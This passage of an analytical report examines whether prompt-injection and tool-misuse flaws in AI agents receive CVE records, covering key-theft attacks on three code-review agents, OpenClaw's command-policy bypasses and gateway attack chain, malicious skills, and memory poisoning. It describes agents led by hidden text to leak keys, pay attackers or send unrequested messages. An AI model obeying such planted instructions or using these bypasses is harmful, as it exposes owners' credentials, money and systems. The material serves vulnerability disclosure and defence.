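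This argument was harder for GitHub to make. It first closed Guan's report, saying that the issue was known and that it couldn't reproduce it. Guan then sent GitHub the code of GitHub's own filter, which showed that the company had tried to keep keys away from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid for it. The filter is good evidence of an implicit policy against the agent reading the keys, because a vendor that didn't mind would be unlikely to build one.

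If the supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree (rule 4.1.1). There is no equivalent rule for when a supplier finds no vulnerability, so an outside CNA may reach its own view. It is less clear what counts as a supplier's decision. Anthropic rated Guan's finding as critical and paid for it, but also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub described its $500 payment as a thank-you for a thoughtful submission. A CNA could reasonably treat Anthropic's rating as a decision that a vulnerability existed, but not GitHub's payment.

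Rule 4.1.2 excludes behaviour with no security impact. It lists an increase in an attacker's access as one example of an impact, and a stranger who obtains a project's keys has gained access. GitHub initially said the issue did not present "a significant security risk", but the rule sets no minimum level of significance. A flaw that poses a minor risk could still have a record with a low severity score.

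Vendors have a better argument under the rules on settings (4.1.3). A CNA should not treat a well-documented change that a user makes to the default settings as a vulnerability, and a project that chose to give keys to jobs started by strangers made such a change. But Claude Code Security Review itself placed no limits on the agent's tools and passed it every key in the job's environment. A CNA should count a default as a vulnerability if it makes the product behave in a surprising or poorly documented way. Whether a maintainer in 2025 would have been surprised that an AI code reviewer could run arbitrary commands is a matter of judgment.

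### Imperfect defences

Rule 4.1.6, which the CVE Program reworded in the new version, may be the most important one for prompt injection. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" means of detecting or limiting attacks should not count as a vulnerability. Some spam will always get through a spam filter, for example, and nobody expects a CVE record for each message.

A model's training to refuse hostile instructions fits this description, as do the protective sentences that Google added to its agent's instructions. GitHub's scanner also fits, because it looks for known patterns, which anyone can avoid by disguising a key. If Guan had only gotten a model to follow hostile instructions, the rule would support a vendor that declined to assign an identifier.

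The rule has two exceptions. One applies when a defence has a specific flaw in its implementation. GitHub's filter protected the agent's commands but left the same keys readable elsewhere on the machine. That looks like a mistake in how GitHub built it, but GitHub called the exposure a known consequence of its design. The flaw Microsoft found in Claude Code Action fits the exception more clearly, because Anthropic had isolated one tool but not another.

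The other exception is for a defence that is fundamentally ineffective. This is a problem for any vendor that says nobody can reliably stop prompt injection. If that is true, and the product's only defence is to ask the model to ignore hostile text, a CNA could conclude that the exception applies and assign an identifier.

The rule also covers only the bypass of a defence. The agents also had excessive permissions, which a vendor could reduce without making the model more resistant to prompt injection. An agent that reviews code, for example, doesn't need permission to run every command, and one that summarises issues doesn't need a token that can change the project's code. A CVE record could describe the excessive permissions as the vulnerability and the prompt injection as the way to exploit it.

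### Counting the flaws

A CNA should count the vulnerabilities in a report by asking whether the vendor could fix each one independently (4.1.9). Guan calls the attack a single pattern across three agents, but it should receive three identifiers if the agents share no vulnerable code, because a fix by Google would not protect Copilot users.

The vulnerabilities in Copilot Agent are harder to count. GitHub could fix its filter without changing the scanner or the firewall, which suggests three vulnerabilities. But Guan's theft depended on getting past all three, and the rules treat conditions that depend on each other as one vulnerability. If a CNA can't tell whether two problems can be fixed independently, it should assign a single identifier.

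Separate rules apply when a product is vulnerable because it uses another product or a specification. If there is a secure way to use that other product or specification, each vulnerable product must have its own identifier. Otherwise, one identifier must cover them all. A CNA could apply these rules to agents built on a language model. Guan advises giving each agent only the tools and keys it needs, which implies that there is a secure way to use the model, or at least a much safer one. That points to separate identifiers.

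When a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the issue (4.4.3). Together, the rules support a record for Guan's Copilot finding and probably one for the Claude finding. The case for a Gemini record is less certain if it rests only on the safety wording that Guan overcame, and stronger if it considers why the agent could publish its own key.

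### Who has to ask for a record?

Somebody has to request a CVE identifier for a vulnerability, because no official looks through GitHub or the press for vulnerabilities that lack one. Guan doesn't mention a request to any CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) in the write-up.

If the vendor is a CNA, it usually decides first whether a flaw gets a public record (4.2.1). Anthropic was not a CNA when Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. According to Callahan's *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, the company became one on 28 July 2026, with authority over the software and services it develops. A new request about the Claude flaw would therefore go to Anthropic.

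If a flaw is already public and the vendor's CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal, so the vendor can delay a record but can't veto it.

When a vendor won't assign an identifier to a flaw that isn't public, the finder's next step depends on the vendor's reason. If the vendor agrees that the flaw is a vulnerability, the finder can now go directly to a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA covers. If the vendor says it isn't a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. A vendor can therefore delay a record more effectively by calling the behaviour intended than by saying it would rather not publish.

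At a January 2026 meeting, members of the CVE Board (2026), which governs the programme, clarified that the 72-hour deadline was meant to start only after somebody had determined that a vulnerability existed. A vendor that is still considering the question might therefore never face the deadline. The rules, revised in August, set no deadline for making that decision about an unpublished flaw.

At the same meeting, the Board discussed a case in which a vendor's CNA did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second CNA disputed this on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. The minutes do not name the parties or the product, so the case may not have involved AI, but it shows that an issue can still get a record after the vendor refuses.

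A flaw may also go unrecorded because each CNA assumes another is responsible. In November 2025, the CVE Board (2025) heard about an experimental channel called "Dibs", where a CNA with a broad scope can claim a prominent public flaw that has no identifier. CNAs had used it to settle more than ten cases by then.

To protect finders, the August rules also added a requirement that a CNA offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict the steps needed to assign it and publish the record. A vendor that accepts requests only through a bounty programme with a secrecy clause would lose its right to decide first. The rule came too late for Guan's original reports, and it helps only finders who know about it.

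### The missing playbook

The CVE Program has tried to write guidance for such cases. It set up an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, and the group began a playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive identifiers. The CVE Program (2025) planned to review a first draft on 12 May 2025, but later CVE Board minutes show that the draft's expected date slipped to 7 July.

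The CVE Board discussed a draft on 1 October 2025. The draft covered prompt injection and flaws in loading model files, and the working group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The Board asked for precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit. It had not decided whether to publish the document as a white paper or a blog post.

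No final version appears to have come out by December 2026. The August rules list no changes specific to AI, although they do forbid a CNA to refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud (4.2.3). The programme seems to have shifted its attention to vulnerabilities that AI finds in other software. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on that subject in July, with more than 700 registrations. It has also outlined a pilot role for AI companies that discover vulnerabilities in large numbers.

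At least one large vendor shares the draft's emphasis on applications. NVIDIA argues that if malicious code runs while a program loads a model, any CVE belongs to the loading software. It similarly argues that in a jailbreak, the model works as trained and the application fails to detect or limit hostile requests. Under this approach, companies that only supply models would avoid most CVEs. It wouldn't help the three vendors in Guan's case, because each also built the application.

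Without a playbook, a CNA must rely on general rules and precedents, which support different decisions. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, had a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue. As in Guan's attack, hostile text led to a leak of private data. The flaw's public record, CVE-2024-3303, appeared in February 2025. CIRCL's copy includes CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, and lists three ranges of affected versions, so GitLab's users could look up whether they were affected.

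### Hosted services and pinned versions

Vendors have practical reasons not to publish a flaw. If a product runs only on the vendor's servers, the vendor can fix it for everyone at once, and a public record may only alarm customers who can do nothing about it. A vendor can also warn affected customers privately, which may reach them faster than a database entry.

The CVE rules allow records for hosted services, as EchoLeak's tag showed, but they don't require one for every flaw. A CNA should publish a record if a vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk (rule 4.2.2.2). A leak that the vendor fixed before anyone exploited it might meet neither condition.

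Of Guan's three agents, only Copilot Agent clearly fits the argument about hosted services, since it runs on GitHub's infrastructure. Even its users have work to do after a fix, because fixing the flaw doesn't cancel a stolen key. Guan advises projects to look for hidden text in old issues they assigned to Copilot. According to Lyons, the attacker in the Claude attack could also hide the evidence by restoring an innocent title, closing the pull request and deleting the agent's comment. A project that received no warning would have little reason to investigate.

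The other two agents run in jobs that the project sets up, and the project can choose which version to use. The example in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* always fetches the latest code, so a project that copied it would have received the repair automatically. But many projects "pin" their tools, meaning they keep one exact version until somebody changes it, so they miss a silent repair. Security specialists often recommend pinning because otherwise an attacker who takes over a tool can push malicious code into every project that uses it.

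Guan told Lyons that some users were definitely pinned to a vulnerable version, but didn't say how many. Google later addressed the same situation in an advisory on Gemini CLI. Most projects would get the fixed version automatically, but Google told those pinned to a specific version to upgrade and check their settings. Google could have issued a similar notice about Guan's finding.

Public code is a poor substitute for a notice, because users would have to read every code change and recognise which one closed a security hole. *Even Claude agrees* describes another of Guan's reports, about a flaw in the sandbox that is supposed to confine Claude Code. Anthropic said that it had already found and fixed the flaw, and that anyone could view the change in its public code. The fix shipped on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report.

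Vendors also have reason to fear a long series of CVE records about one weakness, such as a separate record for each new wording of a prompt injection. The CVE rules already prevent these near-duplicates, because they treat two wordings as one vulnerability if the same fix would stop both.

Narrow repairs could still lead to a series of records. Anthropic blocked the one command that Guan had used, and Guan points out that a different command could achieve the same result. When a repair is incomplete, the rules say a CNA may give the remaining flaw a new identifier or keep the old one. If Anthropic blocked one command at a time and a CNA chose a new identifier each time, new records could keep appearing for years. Limiting the agent to the few commands it needs would probably require only one record.

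An advisory about a permanent weakness could also trigger scanner alerts in every project that uses the tool, because no version is fully safe, and people would soon ignore the alerts. The rules recommend an identifier whether or not a fix exists. In this case the useful part of the advisory would be its instructions, such as requiring a maintainer's approval before the agent reads an outsider's pull request. Anthropic's documentation recommends this setting, but maintainers who installed the tool a year ago may have no reason to reread the documentation.

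### When the vendor calls it intended

People often disagree about whether an AI product's behaviour is intended. ThreatCluster's *AI vendors response to security flaws* reproduces a complaint that AI companies call flaws in their own products "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk". The complaint is one-sided, since some of this behaviour comes with features that users want.

The dispute over MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, affects far more products than Guan's findings do. According to ThreatCluster's *AI Vendors Downplay Security Flaws in Popular Tools*, researchers said in spring 2026 that a flaw in MCP's design put 200,000 servers at risk, and Anthropic declined to patch it. The figure is an estimate of exposed servers, not of servers that attackers have broken into.

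Under the rule on shared specifications, if developers can use MCP securely, each product that uses it insecurely should have its own identifier, and that product's developer is responsible. If they can't, a single identifier should cover the protocol, and Anthropic is responsible. An uncertain CNA should assign separate identifiers. The vendor's claim that the design is sound therefore leads to more CVE records, spread across other developers' products.

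Intended behaviour can also lead to an advisory if the vendor explained it badly. When a user started Claude Code in a new folder, it asked whether the user trusted the files there. The question didn't make clear that answering yes also let Claude Code run files from the folder without asking again. GitLab's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* (2025) records that Anthropic kept the behaviour and rewrote the warning. Users with automatic updates received the new wording, and the advisory gave separate advice to those who updated by hand.

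It is hard to see why an unclearly worded question deserved an advisory in September 2025 when a critical key-theft flaw reported a month later did not. Perhaps it was because Anthropic could fix the question completely by changing a few words, but had no comparable fix for prompt injection.

A vendor's rejection doesn't always keep a flaw out of the CVE list. Phoenix Security reported three command injection flaws in Claude Code's default settings. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a blog post openly hostile to Anthropic, the company closed the report as "Informative", a category for reports that need no action. At least one of the flaws nevertheless has an identifier, CVE-2026-35020.

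## What is found when an agent's flaws are all published?

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a much fuller public record than the three agents Guan tested. Anyone can read its code, and its maintainers publish an advisory on GitHub for each vulnerability they accept. This lets researchers compare hundreds of reports about one agent with the code changes that fixed them.

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the agent in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), the project became OpenClaw on 29 January 2026 and gained 60,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, within four days. By 3 March it had more stars than any other software project on the site. It had no security response team during its first weeks of fame.

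### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw usually runs on its owner's computer, and the owner gives it instructions through an ordinary messaging app. Suppose an owner on a train sends it a Telegram message asking it to find last year's tax return and shrink the file. The request passes through these parts:

1. A channel adapter receives the message and checks that the sender is on the owner's list of permitted people. Each messaging platform has its own adapter.
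2. The gateway, a server that connects the other parts, checks the connection and passes the message on.
3. The message enters the context window, which is all the text the model reads before it responds. The window also holds earlier conversation and stored memory.
4. The model chooses a tool, and tool dispatch sends the request to the file system, the browser or the command line.
5. If the request is a shell command, the command policy compares it with a list of approved commands and asks the owner about anything else.
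6. The command runs inside a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer, or directly on the computer with the owner's rights.

The container is optional. OpenClaw's security policy describes it as off by default and calls this expected for an agent with one trusted user.

Owners can also install skills, which are add-ons from a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill combines a description, written instructions for the model and supporting files such as scripts (Wang, Ba and colleagues, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, 2026). OpenClaw loads the instructions into the context window, where the model can't distinguish them from the owner's instructions.

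### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers the 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, about six a day. A coordinated audit produced 73 of them by 16 February. Another 150 were filed by the end of February, while the maintainers were still merging the first fixes, and 247 more in March and early April.

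The researchers sorted the advisories by the part of the system where the vulnerable operation takes place. They had done the same with an earlier snapshot from February:

| Part of OpenClaw | February snapshot | April total | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
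| Container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plug-ins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The command policy, tool dispatch and the container, which control what the agent can do with its tools, together account for 185 advisories, or 39%. The context window category, which includes prompt injection, accounts for 2.3%.

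The ranking depends on the date of the count. In February, the command policy had the most advisories, and the three parts that control tools made up 54% of the total. Their share later fell because reports about the gateway and the channels grew faster.

Many of the 185 advisories describe ordinary programming mistakes rather than tool misuse. For example, a program might check a file's location before following a shortcut that leads somewhere else. These mistakes matter more in an agent because they can let a manipulated model do things its owner has forbidden.

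*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted the advisories by type of code defect and reached a similar view. OpenClaw had published 602 advisories by 15 May, and the researchers could recover the vulnerable code for 446 of them. Faulty authorization was the most common defect, with 77 advisories, followed by path traversal (31) and command injection (30). CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, was not among the defects with five or more advisories. About a third of the 446 were rated high or critical.

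Zhang and colleagues also used the advisories to test two tools that scan source code for known patterns of bugs. Together, the tools flagged a file involved in the fix for only 31% of the 217 advisories published from April onwards. The researchers then wrote new rules based on 229 earlier advisories, which raised one tool's detection rate from 22% to 67% and the other's from 14% to 75%. One-sentence records like EchoLeak's don't contain enough detail to write such rules. But the rules also raise many false alarms. When the researchers ran them on OpenClaw's current code and checked 25 alarms from each tool, only three of each 25 matched the pattern the rule was written to detect.

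### A filter that misreads commands

The command policy uses a command's text to predict what the command will do. The shell then interprets the same text by its own rules, and the program it starts may apply further rules. If these interpretations differ, the computer can carry out a different action from the one the policy approved.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws of this kind, which the maintainers fixed separately between 22 and 24 February. The first arose because the shell joins certain pieces of text across a line break but the policy didn't, so the policy missed a second command hidden there.

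The second involved a program that contains many small tools, including a shell. The policy recorded which program an owner had approved, but not which tool inside it. An owner who chose "always allow" for one command run through that shell had therefore approved any later command run the same way.

The third involved a sorting utility. The policy blocked the full name of one of the utility's dangerous options, but the utility also accepts shortened names.

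All three flaws come from the assumption that the text of a command is enough to identify what it will do. The researchers suggest that OpenClaw could start approved programs directly, without a shell. This would stop the trick with line breaks, but probably not the other two, because the multi-tool program and the sorting utility interpret their own arguments. The flaws need different repairs, so they would still get three identifiers under the CVE Program's counting rules.

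Li and colleagues list four CVE records for ways to bypass the approval system. In one of them, the command shown to the owner could differ from the command that ran. They compare this flaw to an old type of operating system bug, in which a program checks one thing and then uses another. They also cite Microsoft's assessment that most users let OpenClaw approve whole types of action automatically. A flaw in the approval system adds less risk for those users, because they have already given up much of its protection.

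### The same mistake in many channels

Suwansathit and colleagues closely read the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot and found that 13 came from the same mistaken design assumption. The adapters identified permitted people by names that users could change.

An owner using the adapter for Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, might permit "alice", meaning the account with that permanent identifier. Anyone on the service could then change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. Telegram usernames caused a similar problem, because a stranger can claim a username that someone has given up.

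The project's tests required this behavior. One test for the Telegram adapter checked that a username on the list would let its owner in. After the fix, the maintainers kept the test but reversed the expected result.

Each adapter had its own code for checking senders, so the maintainers had to fix each one. The researchers argue that a single shared function would have prevented all 13 advisories. If that function had contained the same mistake, OpenClaw might have published one advisory instead of 13, even though users of every affected platform would have faced the same risk.

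### When moderate flaws combine

An advisory rates the severity of one vulnerability, but an attacker can use several. Suwansathit and colleagues trace an attack through the gateway that begins with a single tool call and ends with control of the owner's computer:

1. The attacker gets the model to make a tool call that names the attacker's server as the gateway. OpenClaw connects to it and sends its access token.
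2. The attacker uses the token to log in to the real gateway as an operator.
3. The gateway lets operators change the list of approved commands remotely. The attacker adds a program to the list, and the agent can then run it with the owner's rights.

The paper's conclusion calls the flaws moderate, while its abstract calls them moderate or high. Under either rating, an owner who fixed only critical flaws could have left the whole route open. The paper also mentions three advisories, but its reference list gives two, which cover three code changes.

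The attack also needs a real gateway that the attacker can reach. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, but Li and colleagues cite reports from late March of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. OpenClaw's policy puts public internet exposure out of scope, so the exposure that makes this attack practical for a remote attacker would not get its own advisory.

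The attack might well begin with a prompt injection, since the attacker has to influence the model's tool call. The researchers still discuss these as gateway flaws because the checks were missing in the gateway.

### Why prompt injection is only 2.3%

OpenClaw's rules for reports help explain the low figure. A February 2026 version of its security policy excluded all prompt injection attacks. OpenClaw later narrowed the exclusion to attacks that use only prompt injection and don't bypass a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. Under the narrower rule, someone who makes the agent run a forbidden command can report the failed command check, but making the agent write nonsense doesn't qualify.

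An advisory reproduced by OSV mentions prompt injection, but the fault was in OpenClaw's list of settings that the model was not allowed to change. The developers had added new settings without adding them to the list. A model under an attacker's influence could save unsafe values for these settings, including ones that affected which commands could run, and the values could survive a restart.

The advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classify under the context window mostly describe places where OpenClaw passed outside text to the model without marking it as untrusted. This text included Slack channel descriptions, headers in error logs, and the names of links and folders. In another case, one agent received an instruction from another agent that looked as if a person had typed it. OpenClaw fixed this by recording where each message came from.

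The 2.3% therefore covers flaws in how OpenClaw assembles the model's input, not attacks that use prompt injection. This helps explain why it is so much lower than the 18% that Shifat and colleagues found in GitHub advisories across many projects. The classification by Li and colleagues has a separate category for prompt injection, with five subtypes, but gives no example CVE record for any of them.

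### What users complain about

Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, looked at users' discussions as well as the project's own issue tracker. They started with more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security-related. Two language models reduced the posts to 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern. The reviewers then gave each one or more CWE labels, 521 in all, and sorted the labels into eight groups:

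| Group | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, including malicious skills | 61 | 11.7% |
| Poorly protected passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Runaway use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

The table combines both sources, but 63% of the labels came from Reddit. A typical Reddit post received two labels and a typical GitHub issue received one, so the percentages give more weight to posts that list many worries. The injection group also includes ordinary failures to check input, so its 16.7% is not comparable with the 2.3% for the context window.

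The researchers may have missed many relevant posts. They checked 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found none that were relevant, but this is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.5%, or a few hundred posts out of more than 20,000.

Access control is the largest group here, and faulty authorization is the most common defect in the advisories. But the two sources often describe different situations. One user wrote that OpenClaw had "started to send messages in my Discord and Instagram" without permission. The post doesn't establish whether someone bypassed a check, the user had granted too much access, or the model made a mistake. An advisory about access normally identifies the check that failed and the version that fixes it.

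Other users complained that keys were stored as plain text, that there was no log of the agent's actions, or that an agent had used about two million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) while its owner slept. Under the later version of OpenClaw's policy, the likely outcomes for such complaints are:

| Complaint | Would it get an advisory? |
|---|---|
| The owner left the gateway open to the internet | no, public exposure is out of scope |
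| An installed plug-in stole keys | only if it bypassed a security boundary |
| The agent sent messages nobody requested | only if it got past a permission check |
| The agent kept no record of its actions | probably not |
| The agent ran up a large bill overnight | perhaps, if the code lacked a limit it should have had |

Li and colleagues report that the security company Koi Security first found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, and that later reports put the total at 1,184. OpenClaw's advisories contain only 28 entries for plug-ins and skills, and these concern faults in how OpenClaw installs and loads them rather than the malicious skills themselves.

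This division is defensible, since a malicious phone app isn't necessarily a flaw in the phone. But until the attacks became known, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a skill advertised as a way to fetch stock prices, with instructions for users to install a helper program first. The agent passed on the instructions, and anyone who followed them installed the attacker's software. The command policy had no command to check, because the user ran the program. The researchers cite a GitHub issue for this case, not an advisory.

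Users also give each other different advice from that in a typical advisory, which mostly tells people to install a new version. A new version doesn't help an owner who has given the agent a password it doesn't need. Of the 543 suggestions that Akhond and colleagues collected from Reddit comments, 27% were to limit the agent's permissions, 17% to isolate it from the rest of the computer, and 14% to monitor it.

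### How typical is OpenClaw?

OpenClaw's high count of flaws, like TensorFlow's, partly reflects how hard people looked. The project attracted extraordinary attention before it had a mature process for handling reports. Zhang and colleagues tested only OpenClaw, but they expect other agents that run on their users' computers to have similar types of flaw, because those agents have similar parts.

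Counts of the project's published flaws vary by source. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories and at least ten CVE records by April, when Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470. Someone who relied on those trackers would have missed most of the published flaws.

The number of advisories also depends on how many protections a product has. An agent without a command policy can't have a flaw that bypasses one, so OpenClaw's 77 advisories about its command policy exist partly because it tries to restrict commands at all. An agent with fewer protections could have fewer advisories and still put its users at greater risk.

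Sorting flaws by component also involves judgement. Suwansathit and colleagues discuss 17 container advisories under tool dispatch in one passage, but their table lists them under the container. The two components' combined share of 39% is safer to use than their separate figures, because it stays the same wherever those 17 are counted.

A later audit by the security company Trail of Bits found fewer serious problems. It confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The code may have improved, or the auditors may have rated flaws differently from the maintainers. OpenClaw sometimes checked one action or resource and then used another, a recurring problem also seen in February.

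The software has also changed since the spring. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, rebuilt the browser app and added shared cloud sessions, as Pogorelec reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). Shared sessions may not fit a security policy written for one trusted user. The policy excluded reports that people who don't trust each other could see one another's chats on a shared gateway, and more users may now expect protection against that.

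## Are tool misuse and other agent risks under-reported?

When OWASP (2025) launched its list of agent risks, it claimed that companies are already exposed to attacks on agents, often without realising it. If that is right, the public record probably misses many agent flaws. The claim is hard to check because nobody knows how many flaws agents have.

One kind of flaw is under-reported relative to another if a smaller share of its flaws reaches the public record. A low count of tool misuse flaws is therefore weak evidence of under-reporting, because they may be rarer than other flaws. A fast-rising count doesn't rule out under-reporting, because the number of unrecorded flaws may be rising faster.

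Better evidence would come from searching for flaws without relying on existing records. Suppose a team tested 50 agents and found 40 flaws that let an attacker misuse a tool and 40 ordinary web flaws. If 10 of the tool flaws and 20 of the web flaws already had CVE records, the team could estimate that 25% of tool flaws and 50% of web flaws get recorded. Both estimates would probably be too high, because the flaws that are easiest to find would turn up both in the team's search and in the existing records. But a gap that wide would still be good evidence that tool flaws are under-reported. Nobody seems to have done such a study for agents.

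A flaw might be missing from a count because nobody found it, because somebody found it but didn't publish it, or because somebody published it under another name. The last possibility is the easiest to test, because the test requires only one attack and several sets of labels.

### One attack, several labels

A man asks his shopping agent to find a new pump for his dishwasher. The agent can read web pages, and he lets it spend up to $200 on his stored card without asking. One seller's page contains hidden instructions to pay a $150 deposit to a shop that an attacker controls. The agent pays the deposit, and the payment tool works as its developers intended.

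| Scheme | Labels that fit the attack | Does "tool misuse" appear? |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | CWE-1427 (prompt injection), perhaps CWE-356 (missing user interaction) | no |
| OWASP's LLM list | prompt injection, perhaps excessive agency | no |
| OWASP's agentic list | agent goal hijack, tool misuse | yes |
| OWASP's agentic list, one label per report | agent goal hijack or tool misuse | only if the coder chooses it |

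A coder using CWE would probably start with CWE-1427, since the agent couldn't distinguish the seller's text from its instructions. CWE-356 might also fit, because the agent paid without asking. But the man chose the $200 limit himself, so another coder could say no approval step was missing. CWE-250, which covers software with more rights than it needs, fits badly because a shopping agent has to be able to pay.

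OWASP advises developers to have the downstream system authorise each request instead of leaving that to the model. A coder who treats this advice as the standard could also blame the payment service and choose a label for missing authorisation. A later reader could not tell from any of these labels that an agent had misused a payment tool.

Excessive agency is the closest category to tool misuse in OWASP's LLM list, but it applies only if a $200 limit gives the agent more freedom than shopping requires, which is debatable. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition extends prompt injection to include "agentic blast radius", roughly the damage an agent can do once someone has fooled it. A coder could therefore classify the whole attack, including the payment, as prompt injection.

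The new edition also distinguishes the OWASP LLM list, which is for models that serve as components of an application, from the OWASP agentic list, which is for models that act. A coder who used both lists would record the misused payment tool.

Two labels on the agentic list, goal hijack and tool misuse, fit the shopping agent case well. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, defines goal hijack as an attacker changing an agent's goals through the text it reads. That happened to the shopping agent, which then misused its payment tool. If the form allows only one label, a coder who records the first step will choose goal hijack, and a coder who records the harm will choose tool misuse. TechRepublic describes how goal hijack can lead to tool misuse, then to cascading failures and finally to people trusting the agent too much, and a single label would record only one of these risks.

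Experts face the same choice with real cases. At least five of the ten examples in Sotiropoulos's slides involve an agent using a permitted tool harmfully, but the slides list only one under tool misuse. They list the other four under goal hijack, supply chain, unexpected code execution and rogue agents. In the supply chain example, a GitHub tool returns text that looks like advice on what to do next, and the agent follows it using its own valid credentials. The supply chain label is correct, but the example is also tool misuse.

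Attacks that need different defences can also share a label. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, discusses two incidents that carried OWASP's older label for insecure plug-in design. In one, a malicious MCP server secretly copied emails to an outsider. In the other, a project file made GitHub's Copilot run an attacker's code. Chu argues that developers should address the first by checking where a tool comes from and the second by isolating what a tool returns, so a developer who relied on the label could choose the wrong defence.

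Researchers add to the confusion by coining new names. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* uses the abbreviation RTT for attacks in which the attacker's prompt chains an agent's approved tools. Such attacks are tool misuse in almost every respect, but a keyword search for "tool misuse" could easily miss a report that used only the new name.

An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps its ten risks to CWE and to the agentic list, which helps readers translate one heading into another. The mapping can't restore information that the finder left out. For example, if a report on the dishwasher attack mentions only the hidden text, the mapping won't show that there was also a payment.

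### Prompt injection can disappear too

To check practitioners' votes for the same edition, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. OWASP's classifiers could sort 6,639 of them, but the other 1,075, about one in seven, didn't have enough detail. The votes counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the records for one quarter.

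Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but wouldn't have made the top ten based on the records alone. Misinformation ranked far higher in the records than in the vote. The vote and the records largely agreed on excessive agency.

These results suggest that agent failures are not always labeled "prompt injection". One possible reason is that different people write the reports. A bounty hunter knows how the attack got in and usually names the method, while a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing knows only what the agent did and may never learn that a web page contained hidden instructions. If OWASP's classifiers worked from descriptions of harm, they could have filed some prompt injections under excessive agency or sensitive information disclosure.

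OWASP instead says that security teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. But a blocked attack is not an unreported flaw. The low count would suggest under-reporting only if teams were finding working attacks and quietly fixing the flaws behind them. That probably happens, but the count can't show it. ReversingLabs quotes Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, as reading the low count simply as a sign that the defences work.

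### Flaws that nobody finds

Outsiders can run an open-source agent on their own computers and can often test a commercial one with an ordinary account. They usually can't test an agent that a company built for its own staff, for example to approve invoices. Such agents probably offer some of the best opportunities for tool misuse, because companies connect them to payments, customer records and internal systems. The company's own testers may find flaws but have little reason to publish them, since nobody else runs the product.

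Agents that serve customers are easier to reach. In July 2026 the security company Rein Security described a chain of vulnerabilities in an unnamed major retailer's shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026), attackers could have used the five-stage chain to get past the assistant's security controls.

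The finding reached the press, but it is of little use for counting flaws because Rein Security did not name the retailer. Nobody can check whether the flaw has a CVE record or whether another researcher has also described it, and shoppers can't tell whether they used the assistant. Rein Security may have had good reasons for leaving out the name, such as an agreement with the retailer. The case also shows that a flaw in a privately built agent can become public when shoppers, and therefore researchers, can reach the agent. Outside researchers such as Rein Security would be much less likely to examine an invoice agent behind a company's login.

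Memory poisoning is hard to find for a different reason. In the attack on Google's Gemini that Sotiropoulos describes, the attacker gets false text into the assistant's long-term memory, and weeks later the assistant gives wrong answers and follows the attacker's wishes. Chu explains that the agent appears to be saving a memory as usual when the attacker plants the text, and reading one as usual when the text does its harm. No single session contains evidence of both events, so an investigator who examines only the session with the wrong answer will find no attack in it.

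The user might well report the wrong answer as a hallucination, and most vendors that mention hallucinations in their disclosure policies exclude them. The vendor could then reject a report of a successful attack without anyone knowing that an attack had happened.

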